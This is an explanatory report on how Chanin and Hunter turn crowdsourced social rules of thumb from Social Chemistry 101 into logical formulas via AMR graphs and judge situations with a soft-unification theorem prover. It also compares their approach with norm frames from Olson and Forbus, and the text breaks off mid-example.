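# Turning social norms into logical rules for machines, and where the rules fail

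## What are descriptive social norms, and why write them as logic?

Social norms are a group's shared standards of acceptable behaviour. People tend to state them in short sentences such as "It's rude to hang up on someone". Researchers call a sentence that joins a judgement ("it's rude") to an action (hanging up on someone) a rule of thumb. A good rule of thumb applies beyond the case that prompted it. Suppose a program is given this rule and a situation text, which is a short description of something a person did or might do, such as "hanging up on my cousin". The program has to decide whether the rule applies and, if it does, what verdict follows.

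Any adult can easily tell that hanging up on a cousin is rude, because a cousin is someone and so the rule applies. To get the same answer from a program, its builders can train it on many judged examples until its answers resemble people's, or they can write the rule as a formula and have the program prove the verdict. *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning* (Chanin and Hunter, 2023) uses the second approach, and both of the sentences about hanging up come from that paper.

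### What "descriptive" means

Chanin and Hunter took their rules from *Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset that Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built and presented in a paper of the same name. Forbes and colleagues define a rule of thumb as a "descriptive cultural norm", but philosophers and psychologists use "descriptive" to mean different things.

Descriptive ethics records what people judge to be right and wrong, whereas prescriptive ethics tries to work out what is right, regardless of what people think. Forbes and colleagues take the descriptive approach. Their dataset contains "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" because somebody holds that view, and they don't claim that a sound moral theory would support it.

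In social psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) uses "descriptive norm" for what most people do and "injunctive norm" for what most people approve or disapprove of. The two often coincide, since people mostly do what others approve of, but they can differ. In one experiment, the researchers either littered or cleaned the floor of a hospital parking garage, put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car, and watched 139 people return to their cars. When the floor was littered, 41% threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when it was clean. The state of the floor changed the evidence of what other people do, but presumably not anyone's opinion of littering. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many people think is noble but far fewer sign up for.

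Psychologists would call "It's rude to hang up on someone" an injunctive norm, because it expresses disapproval and could survive in a town where everybody hung up on everybody. A psychologist might reasonably expect a dataset of 292,000 descriptive norms to contain counts of behaviour, but this one has none. Forbes and colleagues add to the confusion by also using the psychologists' term within their own scheme, for a label that records how much social pressure surrounds an action. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" in a third way, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Norms in the Wild*, reserving it for rules of pure coordination, such as which side of the road to drive on.

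From here on, this report uses "descriptive norm" as ethicists do, to mean a record of what some group of people judges acceptable. Such a record doesn't imply that the group is right, and whether it has any moral authority is a separate question.

### How people made Social Chemistry 101

The dataset began with about 104,000 one-sentence situations. Some 32,000 were titles of posts on r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions, and 30,000 were titles from r/amitheasshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Another 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, and the last 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Paid crowdworkers wrote the rules, though Chanin and Hunter mistakenly describe the rules as drawn from these sources. The workers read one situation at a time and wrote one to five rules that it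 brought to mind. They produced 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them distinct, averaging ten words each.

Workers were asked to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgement and an action, and it had to make sense to someone who had never seen the situation. For a situation about telling a husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" is acceptable, but "Boats are expensive" is not, because it contains no judgement. Rules also had to be neither too specific nor too vague. If someone had not tipped a cashier last Tuesday, a rule about last Tuesday would be too narrow and "It's rude to be cheap" would be too vague. The preferred rule in the guidelines is "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores", which is sensible, but "usually" is hard to express in a strict if-then rule.

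Workers were also told not to write both a rule and its mirror image. A worker who had written that avoiding your chores is irresponsible, for example, would not add that doing them is responsible. This saves effort, and a human reader loses nothing. But a program given only the first sentence has no rule for concluding that doing chores is responsible, so the instruction matters more for logic than its writers probably intended.

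One situation can call up several rules that point in different directions. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list rules against injuring people, against stealing and against betraying a friend, along with one saying that it is OK to want revenge. Some of these judge the narrator and others judge the friend. Workers therefore marked which person each rule addressed. They also split each rule into its action and its judgement, and then labelled both parts. The main labels were these:

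| Label | What the worker decided | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | How the rule judges the action | Very bad, bad, expected or OK, good, very good |
| Anticipated agreement | What share of people probably agree | Five bands, from almost no one to over 90% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people the worker knows, feel about the action | Five steps, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |
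| Legality | Whether the action is legal where the worker lives | Illegal, depends or tolerated, legal |
| Category | What sort of statement the rule is | Morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" |
| Moral foundation | Which broad moral concern the rule touches | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity |

For the social judgement, workers had to record the verdict that the rule's author intended, even when they disagreed with it. They could reflect their disagreement only in their rating of anticipated agreement. The dataset can therefore include an unpopular rule and mark it as unpopular, which is a sound design for a descriptive project. But the agreement rating is a worker's guess about other people's views, not the result of a poll. To test how much these guesses depend on who makes them, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Women and city-dwellers,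 among others, tended to expect more agreement, though the effects were small.

The dataset also describes the norms of a narrower group than "people". Forbes and colleagues limit their claim to English-speaking cultures in North America. Of the 137 workers who passed the qualifying tests, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more.

### A little logic

First-order logic is the standard formal language for talking about things, their properties and the relations between them. In a simplified form, the rule about hanging up looks like this:

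`hang-up(E) ∧ target(E, P) ∧ person(P) → bad(E)`

The words in front of the brackets are predicates, which are true or false of whatever is inside. `person(P)` means that P is a person, and `target(E, P)` relates an act E to the person P it is directed at. The sign ∧ means "and". The arrow is an implication, "if ... then", with the condition on its left and the verdict on its right. Chanin and Hunter simplify "rude" to "bad", and the formula here does the same. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) give a useful way to read rules of this shape: the program may infer the verdict once it has proved every part of the condition.

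The capital letters are variables, which can stand for anything. Strictly, the formula should begin with "for all E and for all P" (written ∀E ∀P), but logicians often leave this out. It uses "for all" even though the English has "someone", which normally signals "there exists" (∃), because the rule covers any act of hanging up for which there exists a person at the other end. This is equivalent to saying that for every act and every person, if the act is hanging up on that person, the act is bad. A translation program has to make this switch from "someone" to "for all" explicitly, although English speakers make it without noticing.

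The situation text, by contrast, does state that an act of hanging up exists and that its target is a cousin. To reason about them, we can call the act `h` and the cousin `c`. These names are constants, written here in lower case to distinguish them from variables. With them, we can write the situation as three facts: `hang-up(h)`, `target(h, c)` and `cousin(c)`.

The rule asks for a person, though, and the facts mention only a cousin. The program needs one more piece of knowledge, `cousin(X) → person(X)`, or "every cousin is a person". Then a proof goes through:

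1. `c` is a cousin and every cousin is a person, so `person(c)` is true.
2. Put `h` for E and `c` for P in the rule. All three parts of its condition are now true.
3. Therefore `bad(h)`: hanging up on the cousin is bad.

A theorem prover is a program that searches for chains of this kind. If the rule about cousins is missing, the search fails. This means only that the verdict does not follow from what the program was given, and hanging up on a cousin may still be rude. Similarly, the rule about hanging up does not cover other acts, so nobody can conclude from it that those acts are fine.

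The formulas above were written by hand, but Chanin and Hunter's program generates its own from English text. It first converts each sentence into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph that shows the sentence's concepts and who did what to whom.

### The case for explicit rules

Chanin and Hunter write norms as logic, rather than training a neural network to judge situations from examples, because they argue that a network is largely a black box. Networks have picked up racial and gender biases from their training data. In their view, the available methods for looking inside a network offer hints about which features influenced an answer, but no direct way to correct a bad one.

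If the program concludes that hanging up on a cousin is bad, anyone can read the three lines of proof above, find the rule responsible, and change it if they dislike it. For example, one worker, prompted by the confession "I feel threatened by women prettier than me", wrote "It's bad to feel threatened", which seems harsh. If someone deletes the corresponding formula from a set of plain first-order rules, the program loses exactly the verdicts it could not prove without it. Retraining a neural network to change one verdict doesn't guarantee that the others will stay the same.

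Vetting all 260,000 distinct rules would be tedious but feasible. At ten seconds per rule, it would take one reader about 720 hours, or eighteen working weeks. Spotting what the rules imply in combination would be much harder, and Chanin and Hunter's system does not test whether people could do it, because it checks only one rule against one situation at a time. The system can already trace a verdict, but the ability to vet and edit a large body of rules is a proposed advantage of the approach that has yet to be demonstrated.

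They acknowledge that exact symbols are brittle. A rule about a "father" does not match a fact about a "dad" unless someone has specified that the two words mean the same thing. Their system is "neuro-symbolic" because it tries to reduce this brittleness with similarity scores from a neural network, while keeping the proof.

Before any of these datasets existed, researchers wanted machines whose morals people could understand. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed formal logic as a way to keep malicious robots from taking over the world. In slides from the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord asked how people could know in advance, from reasons in clear English, that a robot will behave correctly. Other researchers wrote particular moral doctrines as programs.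 *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes work by Pereira and co-authors on the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that is merely foreseen.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 such machines and sorted them by approach. Top-down systems translate knowledge people already have into a form a machine can use. Bottom-up systems learn from labelled examples, and hybrids combine the two approaches. The researchers consider top-down systems predictable, but warn that the translation can lose or distort what people meant. This warning applies fully to rules of thumb. A trace shows which formula produced a verdict, but it cannot show that the formula means the same thing as the worker's sentence.

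This line of work is still active. Olson and colleagues' system takes instructions such as "Do not share my medical records" and stores each one as a structured norm, with a context, a behaviour and a status of obligatory, optional or impermissible. The system records each norm as a belief of the person who stated it, so the norm is descriptive for a group of one person.

Chanin and Hunter's program fits this tradition slightly oddly because it reasons top-down from explicit rules, but those rules came from crowdworkers with no common theory. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) defends top-down systems on the ground that their ethical theory must be stated, which lets people argue for or against their conclusions. Learned systems often have no stated theory. Rules of thumb provide only part of this benefit. A critic can trace the verdict about the cousin to "It's rude to hang up on someone",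 but no further, because the dataset does not record why hanging up is rude. The closest it comes to a reason is the moral-foundation label, which Chanin and Hunter's program does not use.

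## How does a sentence become a logical rule?

In Chanin and Hunter's program, a parser turns a rule of thumb into an AMR graph, and a converter then turns the graph into a logical formula. The parser loses some of the rule's meaning, and the converter has to add the "if" because the graph doesn't contain one.

### The graph

An AMR graph has a node for each concept in a sentence and a labelled arrow for each relation between concepts. People usually write it as indented text. For "It's rude to hang up on someone", it looks like this:

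```
(r / rude
   :ARG1 (h / hang-up
      :ARG2 (s / someone)))
```

The letter before each slash names a thing, and the word after the slash gives its kind. So `h` is an act of hanging up and `s` is someone. The node `r` is a state of being rude, which AMR also treats as a thing.

The labels that begin with a colon are roles. `:ARG0` is generally the doer of an act and `:ARG1` what the act is done to, while the meaning of higher numbers varies from verb to verb. For hanging up, `:ARG2` is the person at the other end of the line. The sentence doesn't mention who hangs up, so the graph has no `:ARG0`. AMR takes these roles from PropBank, an inventory of word senses and their participants. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025) reports that AMR also has nearly 100 general relations, such as time and location. To negate a concept, AMR adds `:polarity -` to its node, so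 "The boy does not go" becomes `(g / go :ARG0 (b / boy) :polarity -)`.

Standard AMR also numbers the sense of each word, as in `go-02`. Chanin and Hunter delete the numbers because parsers often mix them up, and a wrong number could block a match that should succeed. The drawback is that running a shop and running down a corridor both become `run`.

Parsers learn to draw these graphs from human-annotated examples. The largest collection in Mansouri's survey has about 59,000 English sentences from sources such as news, blogs, discussion forums and fiction. Chanin and Hunter used a ready-made parser from IBM. If the parser draws the wrong graph, the formula will be wrong too, even if the prover makes no mistakes.

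### What the graph leaves out

AMR deliberately ignores much of a sentence's grammar, so that differently worded sentences with the same meaning get the same graph. It drops tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural. Chanin and Hunter mostly welcome this, because a rule about hanging up should apply whether the situation text has "hung up" or "hanging up".

But some of these losses matter for norms. "It's fine to have a girlfriend" and "It's fine to have girlfriends" have the same AMR graph. Mansouri notes that "John eats" and "John is eating" do too, so AMR would not distinguish a man who drinks from a man who is having a drink.

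AMR also doesn't distinguish what happened from what somebody only had in mind. In Mansouri's example, "He wants to go", the going has the same status in the graph as the wanting, although he may never go. Similarly, the graph for the situation "wanting to hit my brother" contains an act of hitting, with the brother as its target. Chanin and Hunter's program searches the situation's whole graph for the rule's action, so a rule against hitting people could apply to somebody who has hit nobody. The crowdworkers cared about this difference, since one of their rules was that it's OK to want revenge. Mansouri describes an extension that adds a role called `:content` to mark things that are only wanted or believed.

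And AMR standardises grammar much better than vocabulary. "He was absent" and "He was not present" mean the same thing but get different graphs.

### From graph to formula

*Expressive Power of Abstract Meaning Representations* (Bos, 2016) gives a systematic translation from AMR into first-order logic. The translation starts at the top node and works down. Each node becomes a claim that something of its kind exists, and each role becomes a relation between two of these things.

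The translation has to remember how each node connects to the one above it. Bos does this with a formula that has a blank in it, such as `ARG0(e, _)`, which means "the doer of e is ...". (He writes it as `λy.ARG0(e, y)`.) If we call this formula φ, the translation of an AMR without negation has three clauses:

- A constant `c`, such as a proper name, becomes `φ(c)`. The constant fills the blank.
- A node `(x / P)` with no roles becomes `∃x(P(x) ∧ φ(x))`. There is an x of kind P, and x fills the blank.
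- A node `(x / P :R A)` becomes `∃x(P(x) ∧ [A with R(x, _)] ∧ φ(x))`. The square brackets mean "now translate A, using this new blank". If the node has several roles, each gets its own bracket.

The top node has nothing above it, so its φ is a dummy formula, ⊤, which is always true. Bos's shortest example is "the teacher shouted", or `(e / shout :ARG0 (x / teacher))`, leaving out the sense number:

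1. The third clause applies to the top node: `∃e(shout(e) ∧ [(x / teacher) with ARG0(e, _)] ∧ ⊤)`.
2. The second clause applies to the teacher, who fills the blank: `∃e(shout(e) ∧ ∃x(teacher(x) ∧ ARG0(e, x)) ∧ ⊤)`.
3. The dummy can go: `∃e(shout(e) ∧ ∃x(teacher(x) ∧ ARG0(e, x)))`.

In English, there is an act of shouting, and there is a teacher who does it.

Bos needs nested brackets to show how much of a sentence a "not" covers, and his full translation has a further clause for negation. Listing every node and role with all the "there exists" signs at the front would be simpler, but it would not show this.

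Applied to "It's rude to hang up on someone", the method produces this:

`∃R(rude(R) ∧ ∃H(:ARG1(R, H) ∧ hang-up(H) ∧ ∃S(:ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S))))`

### From a report to a rule

This formula means that there is a state of rudeness, that it belongs to an act of hanging up, and that somebody was on the other end. In other words, at least one rude hang-up has happened. This is not the norm, because the norm could hold even if nobody had ever hung up on anybody, and the formula would then be false. The formula could also be true if every other hang-up were polite.

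The graph does not show which meaning is intended. Because AMR drops tense, "It was rude to hang up on someone", which could be a complaint about a single phone call, has the same graph as the norm "It's rude to hang up on someone". Standard AMR is also poor at expressing generalisations. Bos shows that it can express "every boy whistled" in a roundabout way, as "there is no boy who did not whistle", but this works for only one "every" per sentence. *Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR* (2019) proposes an extension that marks "every" directly, as often as needed. But the norm about hanging up has no "every" to mark, and a reader knows it is general from the kind of sentence it is.

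Chanin and Hunter's converter uses the fact that a rule of thumb consists of a judgement and an action. It makes the action the condition of the logical rule and the judgement the conclusion, which takes four changes.

**Remove the quantifiers.** Without the "there exists" signs, the formula is:

`rude(R) ∧ :ARG1(R, H) ∧ hang-up(H) ∧ :ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S)`

A prover treats variables without a quantifier as "for all", which is what the rule needs. But without the next change, this formula means that everything is rude and everything is an act of hanging up, which is absurd.

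**Replace "and" with "if-then".** The judgement moves to the right of an arrow:

`:ARG1(R, H) ∧ hang-up(H) ∧ :ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → rude(R)`

The rule now has a condition and a verdict, but it still wouldn't work. The condition requires some R already linked to the act, and the phrase "hanging up on my cousin" doesn't supply one.

**Relabel the variable.** Chanin and Hunter therefore delete the link `:ARG1(R, H)` and make the verdict about H, the act itself:

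`hang-up(H) ∧ :ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → rude(H)`

The conclusion of a more literal rule would be that a state of rudeness exists and belongs to H. The prover would then have to create a new object for each act it evaluated. Logicians do this with function symbols, which Chanin and Hunter don't use. Relabelling avoids the problem and loses little meaning, because most people would take the sentence to mean "this act is rude".

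**Reduce "rude" to BAD.** The final rule is:

`hang-up(H) ∧ :ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H)`

Using one word for many judgements means that the prover has fewer possible verdicts to check.

The final rule does not follow logically from the formula that Bos's method produces, since one hang-up can be rude without all of them being rude. The conversion is reasonable only if the input is a rule of thumb, which the program assumes.

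The rule about hanging up is also unusually short. It has four parts, counting the verdict, while the average rule in Chanin and Hunter's sample of 10,000 has between 13 and 14. A longer condition leaves more room for parsing errors and has more parts that a situation must match.

### From a situation to facts

The situation text is easier to convert because it describes a particular event. In Chanin and Hunter's graph for "hanging up on my cousin", the top node (`h`) is the act, and its `:ARG2` is a person (`p`). AMR represents "my cousin" as a `have-rel-role` relation (`h2`), whose `:ARG0` is the person (`p`), `:ARG1` is the speaker (`i`), and `:ARG2` is the role of cousin (`c`).

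Each AMR graph has a single top node, and every other node must be reachable from it, so the arrow between `h2` and `p` has to point backwards. AMR marks this with the ending `-of`, as in `:ARG0-of`, and the converter restores the arrow's original direction.

Bos's translation would again claim that each of these things exists, and this time the claim is correct. Chanin and Hunter remove the quantifiers and replace every variable with a constant:

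`hanging(h) ∧ :ARG2(h, p) ∧ person(p) ∧ :ARG0(h2, p) ∧ have-rel-role(h2) ∧ :ARG1(h2, i) ∧ i(i) ∧ :ARG2(h2, c) ∧ cousin(c)`

The version printed in their paper instead ends with `:ARG2(h2, i) ∧ cousin(i)`. This gives the speaker and the cousin the same constant, which makes them the same person. This is presumably a typo, because the formula just before it has separate variables for the two. It does not affect the verdict on hanging up, because that rule does not mention cousins.

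Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, explain why constants are acceptable here. When a sentence says that something exists, they assume there is some specific thing that can be named. Logicians call such a name a Skolem constant, and using one is safe as long as nothing else already has that name.

Feng and Hunter use the same kind of parser and Bos's translation to find the unstated premises of arguments, but they name each constant after its concept. "The boy wants to go" includes `arg0(want, boy)`, which is easy to read, but two boys in one sentence would both be called `boy`. If one neighbour insults another, this scheme gives `arg0(insult, neighbour) ∧ arg1(insult, neighbour)`, and the neighbour seems to have insulted himself. Here the method itself causes the cousin mistake. This would be a serious fault in a system for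 social norms, which often concern two people of the same kind. Chanin's converter instead names its constants after the letters in the graph, which are different for each thing. It uses constants by default and adds Bos's quantifiers only on request, according to the documentation reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *amr-logic-converter* page.

In the hand-written proof about the cousin, the program needed an extra rule that every cousin is a person. The real conversion doesn't need it, because the AMR graph already contains a person. But the rule's condition now has `someone` where the facts have `person`, and `hang-up` where they have `hanging`. A prover that accepted only identical words would fail on Chanin and Hunter's example, so their prover also accepts similar words.

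### Four possible verdicts

Every rule in Chanin and Hunter's system ends in one of four verdicts. Three of the examples below come from their paper, and the last is made up:

| Verdict | A rule that would lead to it |
|---|---|
| GOOD(X) | You should always give gifts to people for their birthday |
| ¬GOOD(X) | You shouldn't be friends with your ex's family members |
| BAD(X) | It's rude to hang up on someone |
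| ¬BAD(X) | It isn't rude to leave a party early |

To judge a situation, the prover tries to prove each of the four in turn.

Four verdicts are convenient but crude. If the rules against hanging up on someone (rude), parking beside a fire hydrant (illegal) and kicking a dog (cruel) all end in BAD, a user who gets that verdict can't tell which kind of wrong it means. Nor can the program represent an act that is illegal but harmless, or cruel but lawful. The crowdworkers behind Social Chemistry recorded legality separately and distinguished "bad" from "very bad", but `BAD(H)` omits both distinctions.

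The converter could fix this fairly easily by leaving `rude(H)` alone and adding a few general rules, such as `rude(X) → BAD(X)` and `cruel(X) → BAD(X)`. Proofs would be one step longer, but they would show what sort of badness was involved. Anyone who doubted that everything illegal is bad could also leave out `illegal(X) → BAD(X)`. They can't do that once the converter has written BAD into every individual rule.

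A different problem with the verdict ¬GOOD is that it's too weak. "You shouldn't do that" is a criticism, but "that is not good" is also true of neutral acts such as tying your shoelaces. The system treats GOOD and BAD as separate predicates with no rule connecting them, which rightly leaves room for acts that are neither. But it also means that "You shouldn't lie" and "It's bad to lie" lead to different verdicts on the same lie, and the prover can't derive the second verdict from the first.

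The verdict can also land on the wrong thing. In the rule about hanging up, BAD applies to H, the act. Chanin and Hunter abbreviate the rule about an ex's family as follows:

`(you(Y) ∧ :ARG1(H, Y) ∧ have-rel-role(H) ...) → ¬GOOD(Y)`

Here Y is "you". The program concludes that anyone who is friends with an ex's sister is not good, when the rule was meant to criticise only the friendship. Chanin and Hunter's test would not reveal the mistake, because it counts any proof of the rule's conclusion as a success. The mistake would matter as soon as someone combined rules. If the rule about birthday gifts also applied "good" to the person, anyone who gave gifts and befriended an ex's sister would be both good and not good. That is a contradiction, even though a person can consistently do both things.

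A smaller oddity is that the same formula turns "you", which means anybody in the English rule, into a condition, `you(Y)`. The situation text is about "my ex's sister", so its facts contain an `i` but no `you`.

### A frame with separate slots

The system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) instead stores a norm by filling in a form, called a norm frame, with four slots: the behaviour, the context, the evaluation and the prevalence, which is how often people behave that way. A frame must have a behaviour and at least one of evaluation and prevalence.

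Take the sentence "Do not eat on the bus". A parser first converts it into logical statements: there is an eating event, it takes place on a bus, and the whole is negated. The parser draws its concepts from a large knowledge base of everyday actions and places. Hand-written rules then search these statements for something to put in each slot. One rule recognises the negative command and fills in the evaluation. Other rules find the action and the place:

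```
behaviour:    EatingEvent
context:      Bus-RoadVehicle
evaluation:   Impermissible
prevalence:   (not yet known)
```

The rules also help with ambiguous words. "Run" can refer to a person running or to water flowing, and the parser keeps both meanings. The behaviour slot accepts only actions and states of people, which excludes the water meaning in "You can run in the park". Chanin and Hunter have no comparable check after they delete the sense numbers.

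Olson and Forbus give prevalence its own slot to separate what people do from what they approve of, as Cialdini and his co-authors did. "You should not steal" fills in the evaluation and "People sometimes steal" fills in the prevalence of the same frame, so the two sentences don't contradict each other. Chanin and Hunter's formulas cannot represent the second sentence.

The evaluation comes from words such as "should" and "may". "Should not", "must not" and "do not" all become Impermissible, which is closer to what people mean than ¬GOOD. "Can" and "may" become Optional, on the reasoning that a speaker who thought the behaviour obligatory would have used a stronger word. But "should" and "must" both become Obligatory, so sending a thank-you card could be as binding as stopping at a red light. The list also has no entry for "rude" or "cruel". Olson and Forbus leave other kinds of evaluative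 statement to future work, so their system, as published, couldn't handle "It's rude to hang up on someone".

The context slot is the most useful difference. In Chanin and Hunter's format, a rule against eating on the bus would look something like this:

`eat(E) ∧ :location(E, B) ∧ bus(B) → BAD(E)`

Eating on a bus would be forbidden under both this rule and the frame. But only the frame separates the act being judged from the setting in which the judgement applies, so a program can hold the behaviour fixed and look up the places where it is forbidden. Olson and Forbus's system can answer "Where should I not eat?" in this way. It can also identify when several people are talking about the same norm. In their example, the system collects conflicting opinions about eating on the bus from a bus driver, two friends, a stranger and a sign. It combines all five in one frame and ends up with about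 equal belief, 0.47 to 0.48, that eating there is optional and that it is impermissible.

Separating the context also lets a program check whether a norm applies before anyone acts. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) requires the context to be something that can be true before the behaviour occurs, so the frame's context describes where the person is rather than where the act takes place. A robot that boards a bus can then work out that the norm is active. It could not do this from `:location(E, B)`, which cannot be true until someone eats.

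Both versions of the system did well on short, tidy sentences. The earlier one built a frame for all 100 norms in its test and wrongly built one for only 4 of 135 other sentences. Olson's later version found 48 of 50 norms, missing "You can play songs at concerts" and "You can fart in the bathroom", and Olson judged all 48 frames correct. The researchers wrote or simplified many of the sentences themselves, so these figures are weak evidence of how the systems would handle a crowdworker's phrasing. Olson also concedes that "Karli should not eat in the library" would become a norm for everybody.

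A context slot can still be filled in wrongly. In one of Olson's examples, Karli tells a robot not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, and later adds that it's all right if her son, who is sensitive to smells, is asleep. Olson adds "the son is asleep" to the context of the original frame and describes the result as permission to cook while he sleeps. But the frame's evaluation is still Impermissible. As printed, it forbids the cooking exactly when Karli allows it, and no longer forbids it when the boy is awake. Karli's instructions require two frames, a general prohibition and a permission whose context is that her son is asleep. The program also needs a way to give the permission priority when both apply.

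## How does a prover reach a verdict on a new situation?

Chanin and Hunter's program turns both sentences into logic, producing a rule about hanging up and a list of facts about a cousin. A theorem prover then tries to connect the two by assuming that the verdict is false and looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, the verdict must be true.

### Resolution

The prover finds contradictions by repeating a single step called resolution. Suppose we know that Ann is at home or at work, and that she is not at home or her light is on. If she is at home, her light is on, and if she isn't, she is at work. So she is at work or her light is on. Resolution reaches this conclusion by cancelling "at home" against "not at home" and joining what remains.

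To use resolution, the prover needs every formula as a list of alternatives with "or" (written ∨) between them, which logicians call a clause. "Every cousin is a person" becomes `¬cousin(X) ∨ person(X)`, meaning that each thing either is not a cousin or is a person. The rule about hanging up becomes:

`¬hang-up(H) ∨ ¬:ARG2(H, S) ∨ ¬someone(S) ∨ BAD(H)`

A plain fact is a clause with only one part. To check whether anything in the situation is bad, the prover adds the clause `¬BAD(X)`, "nothing is bad". This clause cancels the rule's verdict and leaves the three conditions, each of which cancels against a matching fact. If nothing is left, the prover has reached a contradiction, so something is bad, and the values of the variables show what it is.

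Chanin and Hunter's prover can print all of these steps, as the examples in tensor-theorem-prover's *Usage* show. By default, it abandons any proof longer than ten steps. A proof takes one step for each part of the rule, including the verdict, so an average rule of 13 or 14 parts would produce no verdict at that setting, however well it fitted the situation, unless it were shortened first.

### Why "dad" doesn't match "father"

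Two parts can cancel only if the prover can make them identical, apart from the "not". It does this by filling in variables, which is called unification. For example, `father(homer, Y)` unifies with `father(homer, bart)` by setting Y to `bart`.

A variable must have the same value everywhere it appears in a rule. In the rule about hanging up, H appears in two conditions, so the act of hanging up must also be the act whose target is a person. If somebody hangs up on a recorded message and then writes to a cousin, only the writing has a person as its target, so the rule does not apply.

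Ordinary unification also requires the predicates to have exactly the same name. In Chanin and Hunter's example, `dad(homer, Y)` does not unify with `father(homer, bart)`. A prover that compares only spelling cannot recognize synonyms, so somebody would have to add a rule such as `dad(X, Y) → father(X, Y)` for every synonym a writer might use.

### Soft unification

Soft unification instead gives each pair of names a score and accepts the match if the score is above a threshold. The idea is older than its use with neural networks. *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) credits it to work by Sessa in 2002, under the name "weak unification". Older systems of this kind typically relied on users to specify which words were similar.

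In *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) had the program learn the similarities. Their neural theorem provers give each name an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the distance between two embeddings is d, the match scores e<sup>−d</sup>, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them until the prover gives high scores to known facts and low scores to corrupted versions of them. A trained prover can apply a rule about `grandfatherOf` to a question about `grandpaOf`.

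Chanin and Hunter skip this training and take their embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. This is understandable, since neural theorem provers are still hard to train, according to *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (Cui, Chionh and colleagues, 2025). In *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods*, Tarau (2025) also uses soft unification, to match facts against text that a language model has written. Because Chanin and Hunter's embeddings are not trained on norms, they reflect how words are used in general, and two words can be used similarly even when a norm treats them differently.

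They wrote a new prover because the existing ones accepted only Horn clauses, which have at most one part without a "not". "It's rude not to thank someone" isn't a Horn clause, because its simplified form, `thank(X) ∨ BAD(X)`, has two parts without a "not". The new prover accepts such clauses, but every step must use one of the original clauses. This restriction, called input resolution, can make a prover miss proofs when the clauses aren't Horn. That shouldn't matter for one rule and a list of plain facts, but it could if someone combined several rules.

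Chanin and Hunter's similarity function works like this:

- If the two names are identical, the score is 1.
- If they differ but both have embeddings, the score is (cosine + 1)/2.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.

The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Adding 1 and halving the result puts the score between 0 and 1. Weber and colleagues use the same formula.

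Soft unification can match different words by comparing their embeddings, but role labels such as `:ARG1` have no embeddings, so `:ARG1` and `:ARG2` score 0 against each other. If the parser gives the cousin the wrong role, the proof fails at any threshold.

Predicates with identical names score 1, whatever their embeddings. RoBERTa gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, so comparing embeddings might have distinguished running a shop from running down a corridor. But the function never compares them, because both predicates are called `run`.

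Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, but the relation "is a kind of" is not. A rule about dogs should cover poodles but not animals in general. The rule `poodle(X) → dog(X)` applies in only one direction. With a similarity score, if "dog" in a rule matches "poodle" in a situation, "poodle" in a rule will match "dog" in a situation equally well, given the same two embeddings.

### The full proof

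To derive the verdict on "hanging up on my cousin", the prover needs only three facts from the situation: `hanging(h)`, `:ARG2(h, p)` and `person(p)`. The scores of 0.96 and 0.93 below are made up for illustration, but the scores of 1 follow from the similarity function.

| Step | Match | Value filled in | Score | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | `¬BAD(X)` |
| 1 | `BAD(X)` with the rule's `BAD(H)` | H = X | 1 | `¬hang-up(X) ∨ ¬:ARG2(X, S) ∨ ¬someone(S)` |
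| 2 | `hang-up(X)` with `hanging(h)` | X = h | 0.96 | `¬:ARG2(h, S) ∨ ¬someone(S)` |
| 3 | `:ARG2(h, S)` with `:ARG2(h, p)` | S = p | 1 | `¬someone(p)` |
| 4 | `someone(p)` with `person(p)` | | 0.93 | nothing |

Nothing is left, so the claim "nothing is bad" was false. The proof set X to `h`, so the verdict is `BAD(h)`, which means hanging up on the cousin is bad.

The parser added the `person` node to the graph, but the word "person" does not appear in the situation text, so the node presumably gets its embedding from the word "cousin". Chanin and Hunter describe a similar case in which a `person` node gets the embedding of the name "Mr Krupp". Step 4 would then compare "someone" with "cousin".

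A proof's score is the lowest score among its steps, here 0.93. If the prover finds several proofs, it returns the one with the highest score. Chanin and Hunter report that a threshold near 0.9 works well, and at 0.9 this proof succeeds. At 0.95, step 4 fails and no other fact could take its place, so the prover gives no verdict.

A lower threshold has the opposite problem. Take the situation "giving money to my cousin". The recipient of a gift is also an `:ARG2`, so the facts include `giving(g)`, `:ARG2(g, p)` and `person(p)`. The only new comparison is between "hang-up" and "giving". If that scores 0.87, another made-up number, the results are as follows:

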